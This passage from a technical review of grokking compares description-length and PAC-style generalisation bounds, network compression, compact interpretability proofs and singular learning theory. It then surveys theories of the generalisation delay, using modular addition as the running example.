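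The theorem shows that small-weight solutions generalise, but it assumes that training reaches one and doesn't explain why. It also depends on the task having a solution that is small by the theorem's measure of size. Addition has an exact solution with small weights, while a typical random table of the same size presumably has none. For a new task, we would have to show that such a solution exists before we could use the bound to learn anything about how much data the network needs.

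## Can compactness be measured in bits and turned into a guarantee?

The bounds on networks with small weights have large or unknown constants, and none gives a useful number for the running example. Compactness can also be measured by description length, the number of bits needed to write down a model in a code fixed in advance. Description length leads to a bound with no unknown constants, and that bound clearly separates a memorised table from a rule. However, it is difficult to find a short enough description of a trained network.

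### A bound for short descriptions

The bound for a finite class divides the failure probability $\delta$ equally among the functions. With infinitely many functions, equal shares would be zero, but unequal shares still work:

1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the training error of one model fixed in advance misleads us by more than $t$ with a chance of at most $e^{-2Nt^2}$.
2. Choose a code that writes each model as a string of bits. Give each model of $K$ bits the share $\delta \cdot 2^{-K}/(K(K+1))$. There are only $2^K$ strings of $K$ bits, so all models of that length together get at most $\delta/(K(K+1))$. Added up over every length, these shares come to at most $\delta$.
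3. Choose $t$ for each model so that its chance of misleading us equals its share. Models with long descriptions get small shares, so they need a large $t$.

Since $\ln(K(K+1))$ is almost the same as $2\ln K$, solving for $t$ gives the following bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model satisfies

$$\text{true error} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2 + 2\ln K + \ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

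Theorists call this a countable hypothesis bound, and Wilson proves it for any shares fixed before seeing the data. The class can contain every program, including programs that memorise. The bound depends on the length of the model that training found, so it can change during training, unlike a class-wide bound.

### Addition modulo 113 in bits

We can now compare three ways of writing down a model that fits the training pairs:

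- A stored table of answers. One answer out of 113 takes $\log_2 113 \approx 6.8$ bits, so 3,830 answers take about 26,100 bits, or 3.3 kilobytes.
- A program. The line `def f(a,b): return (a+b) % 113` has 30 characters of 8 bits each, which makes 240 bits.
- The network's raw weights. There are 226,688 numbers of 32 bits each, or about 7.25 million bits.

For the program, with $N$ = 3,830 and $\delta$ = 0.05, the complexity term is

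$$\sqrt{\frac{166.4 + 11.0 + 3.0}{7{,}660}} \approx 0.153$$

| Description | 1,000 examples | 3,830 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored table | 154% | 154% | 154% |
| 240-bit program | 30% | 15% | 9.5% |
| Raw weights | 5,010% | 2,560% | 1,590% |

The figure for the raw weights is the same 2,560% that came from counting parameter settings, because this code gives every setting the same length. The figure for the table is, if anything, too low, because it leaves out the bits needed to record which pairs the table covers. For 3,830 pairs, that would add about 11,200 bits and raise the bound to 184%.

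The first two rows give the compactness argument with bits in place of parameter norm. Each new example adds 6.8 bits to the lookup table, so $N$ cancels and the complexity term stays at about $\sqrt{\ln 113/2} \approx 1.54$. The program stays at 240 bits, so its complexity term shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$.

The bound also gives a reason to expect the compact solution to be right about new data, which the argument about norms did not. A short description that fits enough examples is probably right about new ones too, whatever the true rule is. An error rate of 15% over the whole table corresponds to 22% on the held-back pairs, because the program makes no mistakes on the training pairs. The sharper argument for models with no training mistakes shows that the program's true error is at most 4.7%.

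Bits and norms give very different thresholds. The program is shorter than the table once there are 36 examples, whereas Varma and colleagues' estimates of the critical dataset size range from about 800 to 2,000. For the threshold in bits to be in that range, the general solution would have to take between 5,500 and 13,600 bits. So the length of a Python program is a poor guide to how compactly a transformer can implement the same solution.

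### The code must come before the data

The proof fails if we choose the code after seeing the data. Suppose we take the network at epoch 1,400 and invent a code in which the single bit "0" stands for it. With $K$ = 1, the formula would limit the network's true error to about 2%, although that error is above 35%. The proof requires us to divide $\delta$ among all the models that training might produce, but here we assigned the shares after training had produced one.

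A code therefore expresses which models we expect before seeing the data. Shalev-Shwartz's lecture course *Introduction to Machine Learning* introduces description length as a way to express prior knowledge without restricting the hypothesis class. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) argues that guarantees favouring simplicity are always relative to a chosen model, so prior knowledge limits how far they can justify preferring simpler models.

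The choice of language matters when the dataset is small. A program in one language can be run in another by adding a compiler, so the two description lengths differ by at most the length of the shortest compiler. Wilson puts this at kilobytes at most, which is negligible next to datasets that can take up terabytes. In the running example, however, the training answers take up only 3.3 kilobytes. Adding one kilobyte to the 240-bit program would raise its bound from 15% to about 87%, and adding two would make it vacuous.

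A network trained on modular multiplication can look complicated when described one way and simple when described another. Earlier researchers had found that transformers trained on this task use waves of every frequency, while those trained on addition use only a few. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) found that this difference comes from the choice of waves used to describe the network. Nguyen kept Nanda and colleagues' architecture and training settings but changed the task to multiplying the numbers 1 to 112 modulo 113.

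Each of these numbers is a power of 3 modulo 113, and the exponent is called its discrete logarithm. To multiply two numbers, we can add their exponents. For example, 17 is $3^5$ and 7 is $3^8$, so their product is $3^{13}$, which is 6 modulo 113. Multiplying them directly gives 119, which is also 6 modulo 113. If we arrange the numbers by exponent, the multiplication table becomes a table for addition modulo 112.

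Nguyen analysed the same trained network with the numbers in both orders:

| | Ordinary order | Ordered by exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Key frequencies in the embedding | none stand out | 4 |
| Gini coefficient (0 = evenly spread, 1 = fully concentrated) | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The weights are identical in both columns, so the number of components depends on how we describe the network as well as on its architecture. In follow-up runs, about 80% of random starting points led to the same mechanism.

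This doesn't make description length arbitrary. One extra bit at the start of each description is enough to specify which of the two orders it uses, and ten bits would cover a thousand orders. We can therefore allow for many languages with a few extra bits, provided we list them before seeing the data rather than choosing one afterwards because it makes the trained network look simple.

### Does the older theory already explain grokking?

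Wilson uses countable hypothesis bounds and the related PAC-Bayes bounds to argue that deep learning needs no new theory of generalisation. In this view, a model can be flexible enough to fit anything and still generalise well if it is biased towards simple solutions. One example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty on each term that grows with its power. It fits simple data with mostly low powers, but can still fit pure noise perfectly.

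These bounds can be informative for real networks, including language models. Wilson cites one that limits the error of an image classifier with millions of parameters to 16.6% on CIFAR10. To get such a bound, we train the network in any way, compress it and put the file size into the formula. The compressed file need not be the shortest possible description, because any description gives a valid upper limit.

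In grokking, the bound can in principle distinguish the network at epoch 1,400 from the one at epoch 14,000, but it doesn't explain why training moves from a long description to a shorter one. Wilson argues that simple solutions take up far more of the space of possible weights than overfitted ones, so most training methods will find a simple one, and an optimiser would have to be "actively adversarial" to end up at a bad one.

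Grokking is hard to reconcile with the strong form of this claim, because an ordinary optimiser found the memorising solution first in all five of Nanda and colleagues' runs. The claim may still hold for large networks on natural data, or for the solution that training eventually reaches. Wilson leaves open the question of why larger networks seem biased towards more compressible solutions.

### Compressing a network while it groks

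DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues tracked description length through training in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*. Their transformers had the same dimensions as the one in the running example and learned addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. (For subtraction and division they used two layers.)

Compressing the weight file directly reveals almost nothing. The weights still contain random digits from initialisation and training, which no program can shorten. With the standard compression program bzip2, the file size stayed nearly flat throughout. DeMoss and colleagues therefore used lossy compression, which discards details that barely affect the training loss, much as JPEG discards details of a photograph that the eye doesn't notice:

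1. Rank reduction replaces a weight matrix with a product of two thinner ones. A 512 × 128 matrix has 65,536 entries, but an approximation of rank 10 needs only 10 × (512 + 128) = 6,400 numbers.
2. Rounding replaces every remaining number with the nearest multiple of some step size.
3. bzip2 compresses the result.

An automatic search looks for the rank and step size that give the smallest file while changing the training loss by less than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The resulting files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those produced by direct compression.

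Complexity rose while networks trained with regularisation memorised, then fell as they generalised. Without regularisation, complexity rose and stayed high, and the networks never generalised. The rise and fall also appeared with other tolerances.

The rise and fall within a single run is better evidence than the comparison between networks, because the unregularised networks differ from the others both in how they trained and in whether they generalised, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. The pattern also depends on the compression method. With rounding alone, the files were about twice as large, and the rise and fall was not detectable in networks trained with ordinary weight decay on addition or subtraction. A smaller file may mean that the network has become simpler, or only that its patterns now suit the compression method better.

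DeMoss and colleagues also explain why a small parameter norm doesn't guarantee a short description. If a weight can be as large as $r$ and matters down to a precision of $s$, it can store about $\log_2(r/s)$ bits. Weight decay reduces $r$, but halving $r$ saves only one bit per weight, and the network can still store information in the fine digits. They therefore designed a regulariser that combines weight decay, random noise on the weights during training, and a penalty that favours matrices of low effective rank. The noise makes the fine digits useless for storing information. This regulariser produced the most compressible networks.

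Even so, every resulting bound was vacuous. DeMoss and colleagues don't find this surprising, given such large networks and so little data. Their training set for addition contained 20% of the table, about 2,550 pairs. We calculate that for the bound to fall below 100%, the whole network would have to fit into about 7,300 bits, or 0.03 bits per weight. For the 3,830 pairs of the running example, the limit is about 11,000 bits.

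The tolerance $\varepsilon$ causes another problem, because the guarantee applies to the compressed network, not the original. In the main experiments $\varepsilon$ was 1. A wrong answer can have a loss as low as $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so an average loss of 1 is compatible with any error rate, even on the training pairs.

### A short algorithm in a long network

A rough count for the Fourier circuit suggests why a network that runs a 240-bit algorithm needs so many more bits to describe. Its embedding uses a sine and a cosine at five frequencies, and each of these ten waves has its own direction in a space of 128 dimensions. That makes 1,280 numbers, or 5,120 bits if we allow only 4 bits for each. If each of the 512 neurons needs a frequency, a phase and a strength, at 4 bits each, that adds another 6,144 bits. The total of 11,264 bits is already above the limit, without counting the attention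 heads or the output.

Most of these bits record arbitrary choices. Other directions and phases would have worked equally well, but a description of this particular network has to include the ones it learned. PAC-Bayes bounds can leave out some of these bits, because the description only has to specify a group of networks that work about equally well.

The final network also has a much shorter description. It gives the right answer for every pair, so it computes the same function as the 240-bit program. Because the error depends only on the network's answers, the bound of 15% applies to it too. But to know that the two functions are the same, we have to check all 12,769 pairs, which gives us the exact error and makes the bound unnecessary. A useful guarantee would need a way to show, with less computation, that a network follows a short algorithm.

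### Proving accuracy from an explanation

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed such a method for a different task. Their networks receive four numbers from 0 to 63, which gives about 16.8 million possible inputs, and must output the largest. The 151 networks each had a single attention head and no block of neurons, and differed only in their random starting points. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

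The networks use a simple algorithm. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to, so the largest number usually dominates the output.

Each proof combines a calculation with a general argument. The calculation gives a lower bound on one particular network's accuracy, and the argument shows that the calculation never overestimates accuracy, whatever the weights. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies, measuring each proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in its calculation.

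| Strategy | Operations (about) | Accuracy proved (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second strategy works because of how attention averages its inputs. If the network is right on certain simpler inputs made from the same numbers, it must also be right on the original input. The third strategy needs even less computation because it treats parts of the network separately and assumes they combine in the worst possible way.

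These guarantees apply to one network's weights and all possible inputs, with no training sample or failure probability, so they can distinguish a network that has memorised from one that has generalised. They also test the explanation. Among proofs of the same type, accuracy bounds were tighter for networks whose attention pattern was closer to the simple one in the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats this as a general standard, by which a good explanation should allow a tighter bound from a proof of the same length, or an equally tight bound from a shorter one.

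The main obstacle is the unexplained part of the network. It may be harmless noise in practice, but a proof must allow for the largest error it could cause. When Gross and colleagues simplified three matrices separately, each simplification caused only a small error. But the worst-case limit on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound useless.

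The running example would have the same problem. Its five key frequencies leave a small part of the logits unexplained, and a proof would have to show that this part changes no answers. For addition modulo 113, we can easily run the network on every pair instead. Compact proofs would matter for tasks with too many inputs to check, but the noise is likely to be harder to control in those tasks.

### The learning coefficient

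Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory measures a network's complexity by how precisely its weights have to be set. The nearby weight settings whose loss is at most $\varepsilon$ higher than the trained network's form a region. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon^\lambda$, apart from logarithmic factors. The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient.

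The effective number of parameters is $2\lambda$. If the loss rises as $w^2$ when one weight moves away from its best value by $w$, the weight has to stay within $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of that value to keep the rise below $\varepsilon$, which contributes 1/2 to $\lambda$. With $d$ such weights, $\lambda = d/2$. A weight that doesn't affect the loss contributes nothing, and one for which the loss rises only as $w^4$ contributes 1/4, so it counts as half a parameter. In neural networks the effective number is usually well below the actual number, because many different weight settings compute the same function.

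The learning coefficient is related to description length. The larger the region of settings that work, the fewer bits it takes to specify one of them. With $N$ examples, differences in loss much smaller than $1/N$ don't matter, and finding a region of volume $N^{-\lambda}$ takes about $\lambda\log_2 N$ bits. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) proved in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that a code with this excess length exists, apart from smaller terms, if the model can represent the true distribution and some technical conditions hold. For 3,830 examples, each effective parameter takes about 6 bits. They also found that language models with a higher estimated $\lambda$ tolerated less rounding of their weights.

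The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which starts with some probability for every setting of the weights and updates these probabilities on the data. The probability that remains in a region is proportional to $e^{-F}$, where $F$ is the free energy:

$$F \approx N L + \lambda \ln N$$

Here $L$ is the lowest average training loss in the region. The formula follows from the volume of the settings whose loss is within about $1/N$ of $L$, which hold most of the remaining probability. That volume is about $N^{-\lambda}$, and the data multiply the probability of these settings by about $e^{-NL}$.

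The first term rewards a good fit and the second penalises complexity. If a memorising region and a generalising region have the same training loss but $\lambda$ values that differ by 10, then with 3,830 examples the region with the lower $\lambda$ gets about $10^{36}$ times as much probability. This resembles the argument about weight decay, but the penalty comes from volume instead of parameter norm.

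However, $N$, the number of training examples, stays the same throughout a grokking run. The formula therefore predicts which solution a Bayesian learner would prefer, but not when, or whether, gradient descent will move to it. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*.

### Measurements and derivations

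Nobody can calculate $\lambda$ exactly for a typical trained network, so researchers estimate it by randomly moving the weights around near their trained values and measuring the average rise in training loss.

Cullen and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ for two-layer networks that add modulo 53, using 1,024 neurons that square their inputs. Averaged over 100 random starting points, $\lambda$ rose to a peak and then fell while test accuracy climbed sharply and training accuracy hardly changed. The estimate uses only training data, so its fall can't simply reflect the improvement on held-back pairs. After the networks had generalised, $\lambda$ kept falling but a standard measure of the loss's curvature started to rise, so the two measure different things.

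Their derivations don't explain this fall. For modulus $p$ and $M$ neurons, they derive a $\lambda$ of $\frac{1}{2}M(3p-1)$ for the generalising solution and at most $\frac{1}{2}pM$ for the memorising one. With $p$ = 53 and $M$ = 1,024, these values are about 80,900 and at most about 27,100. By these formulas, the generalising solution would be at least about three times as complex as the memorising one, so $\lambda$ should rise.

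The two values are not directly comparable, because the memorising formula treats the first layer as fixed and counts only the output weights. Cullen and colleagues call the generalising value a generic reference and note that it would be lower if many neurons were redundant. It would fall below 27,100 only if the network could work with at most about 343 distinct neurons. But in their experiments the final $\lambda$ grew in proportion to the number of neurons, which they take as evidence that a wide network is not just a small one with redundant neurons added.

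In *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, Junjie Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) also combine a measurement with a derivation, but for two different systems. For the measurement, they trained a 48-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97, sorted its weights into four levels, cut the matrices into small blocks, and estimated how short a program could produce each block. The total estimated length stayed high until about step 1,000, fell sharply by step 10,000 and was lowest at step 100,000. Simply shrinking all the weights would not have lowered the total, because the levels depend only on how the weights rank within a layer.

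They derived a fall in $\lambda$ from about $p^2/2$ to $p/2$, or from roughly 4,700 to 49 for $p$ = 97, for a much simpler model designed for the purpose. They did not measure $\lambda$ in this transformer. The simpler model's training objective explicitly penalises the number of nonzero weights, so that number is expected to fall. They state that the derivation proves nothing about transformers trained in the usual way.

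Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether free energy predicts how long grokking takes. The idea comes from chemistry, where the speed of a reaction depends exponentially on an energy barrier. Of 500 small networks trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 53, 168 grokked. The logarithm of the delay changed with the difference in free energy in the expected direction, but the difference explained little of the variation between runs. A similar test on another kind of network was inconclusive.

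Two other results in the same paper give reason for caution about $\lambda$. In a task with sine waves, a wide network that memorised had a lower $\lambda$ than a simple model that generalised, so a low value doesn't identify the generalising solution when the architectures differ. The estimates for polynomials also came out below the known theoretical value, probably because of errors in the estimates. Lakkapragada suggests instead that limiting the inputs to a short interval lets different polynomials give the same function, but two different polynomials can agree at only finitely many points.

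The chemical analogy is also incomplete, because the speed of a reaction depends on the height of the barrier between the starting and final states, and the experiment measured only the difference between those states. Lakkapragada leaves estimating the barrier to future work.

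## What sets the length of the delay, and is weight decay needed?

Generalisation bounds and measures of compactness are about which solution training ends in, not how long it takes to get there. Nanda and colleagues could not predict from their measures when a network would generalise. Theories of the delay start from the training procedure. Some give a formula for the number of steps, and several cover models that generalise late without weight decay. Such models are a problem for explanations based on parameter norm.

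### Weights that the data do not constrain

The simplest case with a complete proof is ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on the sum of squared weights. Xu and colleagues study a model $w \cdot x$ with $m$ features and $n$ training examples, where $m$ is much larger than $n$. The weights start at random values, and gradient descent minimises

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i (w\cdot x_i - y_i)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$$

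where $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay. The right outputs come from some fixed weight vector $w^*$.

The training inputs span only $n$ of the $m$ directions in which $w$ can move. Let $w_\perp$ be the part of $w$ at right angles to all the training inputs. Changing $w_\perp$ doesn't change any training prediction, so only the penalty acts on it. With learning rate $\eta$, each step of gradient descent gives

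$$w_\perp \;\to\; (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_\perp$$

The rest of $w$ quickly moves to fit the training data. New inputs also point partly in the directions of $w_\perp$, so its random starting values spoil predictions on new data until weight decay removes them.

To calculate the delay, suppose that the right output is always zero. After the model has fitted its training data, its test loss (the average squared error) is proportional to $\|w_\perp\|^2$, so each step multiplies it by $(1-\eta\lambda)^2$. The number of steps it takes to fall from $E$ to $c$ is

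$$t = \frac{\ln(E/c)}{-2\ln(1-\eta\lambda)} \approx \frac{\ln(E/c)}{2\eta\lambda}$$

Xu and colleagues' default settings are $n$ = 100, $m$ = 1,000, $\eta$ = 1 and $\lambda$ = 0.0001, with inputs and starting weights scaled so that the test loss starts at about 1. The training data constrain a tenth of the directions, so the test loss is still about 0.9 after fitting. It then takes another $\ln 90 / 0.0002 \approx 22{,}500$ steps to fall to 0.01. We estimate from their formula that the training loss falls below 0.01 within about 1,500 steps.

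Halving $\lambda$ doubles the time to generalise but hardly affects the time to fit the training data. The delay grows only logarithmically with the size of the starting weights. In experiments, linear models followed these relationships closely, and a two-layer ReLU network showed the same general pattern.

The final stage of the proof uses Rademacher complexity. At the minimum of the penalised loss, the norm of $w$ can't exceed that of $w^*$, because $w^*$ fits the data perfectly and would otherwise have a lower penalised loss. The final model therefore belongs to a class of linear functions with small weights, and the number of examples it needs to generalise depends on the size of $w^*$ and the inputs, not on the number of features. So classical theory correctly predicts that the final model generalises, but the length of the delay depends on how long $w_\perp$ takes to shrink.

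If all the weights started at zero, $w_\perp$ would stay zero, and the model in the example would generalise as soon as it had fitted the data, even without weight decay. In this model, weight decay is needed only to undo the random starting weights. The features never change, so grokking doesn't require a network to learn new ones. However, the test loss falls by the same small percentage at every step, so ridge regression explains a long delay but not a sudden jump.

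### Why the change can be sudden

*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, by Lyu, Jin and colleagues, proves that the change can be sharp in networks whose output scales as a fixed power of their weights. The result applies when training starts from weights $\alpha$ times their normal size, with $\alpha$ large, and uses weak weight decay.

When the weights are this large, a tiny change in their direction changes the outputs enough to fit the data. The network therefore stays in the kernel regime, with its features fixed. Meanwhile, weight decay shrinks the weights roughly as $\alpha e^{-\lambda t}$, where time $t$ is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Once $\alpha e^{-\lambda t}$ is close to 1, small changes in direction are no longer enough, so the network leaves the kernel regime at about

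$$t \approx \frac{\ln\alpha}{\lambda}$$

Soon afterwards, the weights approach a solution that meets the standard conditions for the smallest norm, or for the largest margin relative to the norm. As $\alpha$ grows, the switch takes up a shrinking share of the total time, so it looks sudden.

Whether the switch helps depends on the task. In one example, the inputs have 100,000 features, only three of which matter. Each weight is written as a difference of two squares, which makes early training favour a small sum of squared weights and late training a small sum of absolute weights. With constants left out, Rademacher bounds suggest that the early solution needs about 300,000 examples to generalise and the late one about 100. Lyu and colleagues trained on 256 examples, and test accuracy jumped to 100% late in training. On another task, where the early preference was the right one, test accuracy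 started at 100% and later fell to nearly 50%, which they call "misgrokking".

We can check the formula for the delay against their experiment, which trained a model on 5% of the entries in an ordinary 97 × 97 multiplication table. With $\alpha$ = 10, a learning rate of 0.1 and $\lambda$ = 0.0001, the formula predicts a switch after about 230,000 steps. The model fitted the training entries in about ten steps, and its test loss dropped after about a million. The prediction is too low by a factor of about four, which is reasonable for a formula that is exact only in the limit of very large $\alpha$.

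Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, propose a similar formula that uses the norms of the two solutions:

$$\text{delay} \;\propto\; \frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\,\ln\frac{\|\theta_{\text{mem}}\|^2}{\|\theta_{\text{post}}\|^2}$$

Here $\theta_{\text{mem}}$ is all the network's weights when it has memorised the training data, and $\theta_{\text{post}}$ is all its weights after it has generalised. With AdamW, the weights can shrink at a rate somewhat faster than $\eta\lambda$. In 293 runs, the delay varied with weight decay, learning rate and the ratio of norms roughly as predicted. Estimates made at the moment of memorisation were wrong by 34.6% on average across 60 random starting points.

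The formula is less accurate if we apply it directly to addition modulo 113. In Truong and colleagues' experiments, the squared norm was between 7.5 and 28.5 times larger before generalisation than after it. With $\eta\lambda$ = 0.001 and a constant of 1, that gives a delay of 2,000 to 3,400 steps, but the running example took about 8,600. One likely reason is that weight decay can't shrink the memorising weights freely, because shrinking them raises the training loss until another circuit can replace them. The proof also treats the network as linear near its solutions, and the width that guarantees this is far greater than the 128 dimensions of the networks tested.

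### Learning features late

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues argue in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) that weight norm affects the delay only indirectly. In their account, a network first fits the training data in the kernel regime, using features poorly suited to the task, and later learns better ones. They argue that grokking requires poor initial features, slow learning of new ones, and a moderate amount of data.

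Their main evidence against a norm-based account is a two-layer network that grokked addition modulo 23 while its parameter norm increased. They trained it on 90% of the addition table, using plain gradient descent, squared error and no weight decay.

They also controlled the delay without changing the initial weights, by multiplying the network's output by a constant $\alpha$ (not the same $\alpha$ as in Lyu and colleagues' proof). If $\alpha$ is large, small changes in the weights can fit the data, so the features hardly change. If $\alpha$ is small, the weights must move far, and the network learns new features from the start. In the one-layer transformer from the running example, reducing $\alpha$ to 0.15 almost eliminated the delay.

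This experiment separates the two questions. Rescaling the output multiplies the logits of memorising and generalising circuits by the same factor, so it shouldn't change which circuit is more efficient, but it does change how quickly the network leaves its initial features. Large initial weights have the same effect as a large $\alpha$, which explains why earlier researchers found that the initial norm affects the delay.

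Kumar and colleagues studied the process in a task whose target is the square of one hidden combination of $D$ inputs. A kernel method needs about $D^2$ examples to learn this target, whereas a network that learns features can do so with about $D$. With a number of examples between these two, the network began by fitting the data with linear functions, which made the test loss rise. Its weights then aligned with the hidden combination, and the test loss fell.

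The theory doesn't give a precise formula for the time or the amount of data needed. Kumar and colleagues suggest that weight decay may speed up the change by pushing a network out of the kernel regime, so their results don't rule out a role for weight decay when it is used. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) says that the correlation between norm and grokking is widely observed but that the causal relationship is unclear.

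### One useful feature among many irrelevant ones

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, give a model in which weight decay can lengthen the delay or prevent generalisation altogether. Each input has one useful feature, equal to the label (+1 or −1) multiplied by a small number $\varepsilon$, and $d$ irrelevant features made of random noise. The model's output is

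$$f(x) = uv\,x_{\text{useful}} + w\cdot x_{\text{noise}}$$

The useful feature determines the label exactly, but it is weak, and its weight is the product of two parameters that both start small. The irrelevant features can fit most of the training labels by chance, and their weights adjust quickly.

Let $\theta = \varepsilon uv$ be the useful feature's contribution to the output, which should end at 1. If there are fewer irrelevant features than examples, they leave a share $\rho = (n-d)/n$ of the squared error unexplained. Only this remainder drives the learning of the useful feature. After the irrelevant weights have settled, $\theta$ approximately follows

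$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = 2\varepsilon\rho\,\theta\,\Big(1-\frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon\rho}-\theta\Big)$$

Growth is slow at first because it is proportional to $\theta$ itself. Without weight decay, the time to grow from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$ is

$$T = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon\rho}\ln\frac{\theta_1(1-\theta_0)}{\theta_0(1-\theta_1)}$$

One of their settings has 400 examples, 360 irrelevant features and $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, so $\rho$ = 0.1. To reach a test accuracy of 95%, $\theta$ must grow to about 0.83. If $\theta$ starts at 0.01, we can calculate how long it takes to get there with different strengths of weight decay.

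| Weight decay | Final value of $\theta$ | Time to 95% test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,100 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9 | 3,900 |
| 0.0002 | 0.8 | never |
| 0.001 | 0 | never |

Weight decay is harmful here because the useful feature needs much larger weights than the noise does. For $\theta$ to reach 1, $u$ and $v$ must both be 10, so their squares add up to 200, while the weights that fit the noise have a sum of squares of only about 9. Training still moves to the useful feature because the noise can't fit the labels completely. When Gning and Dohmatob trained the model without weight decay, it grokked at about the predicted time.

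This is a clear counterexample to the claim that grokking always moves a network to a solution with a smaller norm. But it differs importantly from the running example, where the network can memorise every training pair. If the irrelevant features outnumber the examples, they too can fit every label. Gning and Dohmatob's approximate analysis then predicts that the useful feature disappears and test accuracy stays at 50%.

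The delay also grows when there are almost as many irrelevant features as examples. With 395 irrelevant features, $\rho$ falls to 0.0125, so the useful feature takes eight times as long to learn. The remaining noise weights are also larger, so test accuracy can stay low for some time after the network has learned most of the useful feature.

An even simpler model can also improve late in training. Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, study a linear classifier $w\cdot x + b$ under gradient descent with an exponential loss and no weight decay. The best boundary passes through the origin, so $b$ should be zero. But if more of the training points nearest the boundary belong to one class than to the other, training pushes $b$ towards a non-zero value.

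The boundary's distance from the origin is $|b|/\|w\|$. It shrinks only because $\|w\|$ keeps growing, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Late in training, halving the distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million. Delayed generalisation here means only that test accuracy settles later than training accuracy, so the effect can be much milder than in the addition network.

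### Rounding errors and slingshots

Some networks fail to generalise without weight decay because rounding removes part of the training signal once the logits are large. Prieto and colleagues tested this on a network with two hidden layers, trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 113 without weight decay. With the standard softmax function, test accuracy never improved. They replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that grows only linearly for positive logits, which avoids the rounding problem. With this change, the same network grokked, and its parameter norm increased substantially.

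In another experiment, Prieto and colleagues removed from each update the part that points along the current weights, since that part mostly scales up the logits. A transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 then reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, with no weight decay and no initial period of overfitting. This suggests that for much of the usual delay, training makes the network more confident in its existing answers. The delay also depends on how the numbers are encoded. When they replaced the separate symbol for each number with a short binary code, which made memorising harder, training and test accuracy rose together.

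Notsawo and colleagues also observed grokking while the norm rose, in networks with an ℓ1 penalty. They found that carefully selecting the training data can reduce the delay without changing the penalty.

Rounding also explains a phenomenon that researchers once proposed as a cause of grokking. In 2022, Thilak and colleagues described "slingshots", in which the training loss stays near zero, suddenly spikes and falls again. The spikes often coincided with jumps in test accuracy. Barron and colleagues explain them as follows:

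1. The logits grow until rounding removes the gradient for the right answers.
2. With almost no gradient, the running average by which Adam and AdamW divide each gradient shrinks towards zero.
3. Eventually some logits fall back below the rounding limit, and their gradients return.
4. Dividing these gradients by a tiny average produces a very large step, and the loss spikes.

*Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) found that the spikes disappear when only the loss calculation uses 64-bit arithmetic. Barron and colleagues instead rewrote the calculation so that the gradient never rounds to zero. On addition modulo 31 with weight decay, the spikes disappeared and all five networks grokked faster. Final test accuracy averaged 100%, compared with 94% for the standard code.

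Without weight decay, a single spike reduced test accuracy from 61% to 23% on a task that adds two squares modulo 97, while the corrected version continued to 85%. Slingshots are therefore not necessary for grokking and can prevent it. But in some networks that rescale their activations, they may help by accident, because each spike enlarges the weights and so makes later steps smaller relative to them.

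### Removing the delay by changing the architecture

Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, removed the delay by constraining a transformer. The main constraint forces the vectors that pass between its layers to have length 1, so they can store information only in their direction. Yildirim also limited the size of the logits. The task was addition modulo 113 with 30% of the table for training, as in the running example, and each result below is an average over ten runs.

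| Network | Epochs to generalise, learning rate 0.0001 | Epochs to generalise, learning rate 0.0006 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with layer normalisation | 54,160 | 7,800 |
| Fixed length, weight decay 1 | 2,400 | 1,560 |
| Fixed length, no weight decay | 2,480 | 820 |

In the fixed-length networks, training and test accuracy rose together. Keeping only the five strongest frequencies preserved more than 99% of these networks' accuracy, which shows that they still used a Fourier circuit. Limiting the logits alone did not remove the delay.

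The standard network's results fit the formulas based on weight decay quite well. Multiplying the learning rate by 6 made generalisation about 6.9 times faster, close to the sixfold speed-up expected if the delay is inversely proportional to the learning rate. The fixed-length networks don't need weight decay, but they don't directly test the role of parameter norm, because the constraint applies to the vectors inside the network, not to its weights.

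Yildirim also removed the delay by making each attention head read equally from all three positions, so the network could not treat $a$ and $b$ differently. With layer normalisation, all ten of these networks reached 100% test accuracy without a long period of memorisation.

The fixed-length design helps only if it suits the task. On permutations of five objects, none of the ten fixed-length networks generalised within 100,000 epochs, with or without weight decay, although all fitted the training data. Eight of the ten standard networks did generalise. The design probably works on addition because that task has a solution built on circles.

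### Does gradient descent have its own preference?

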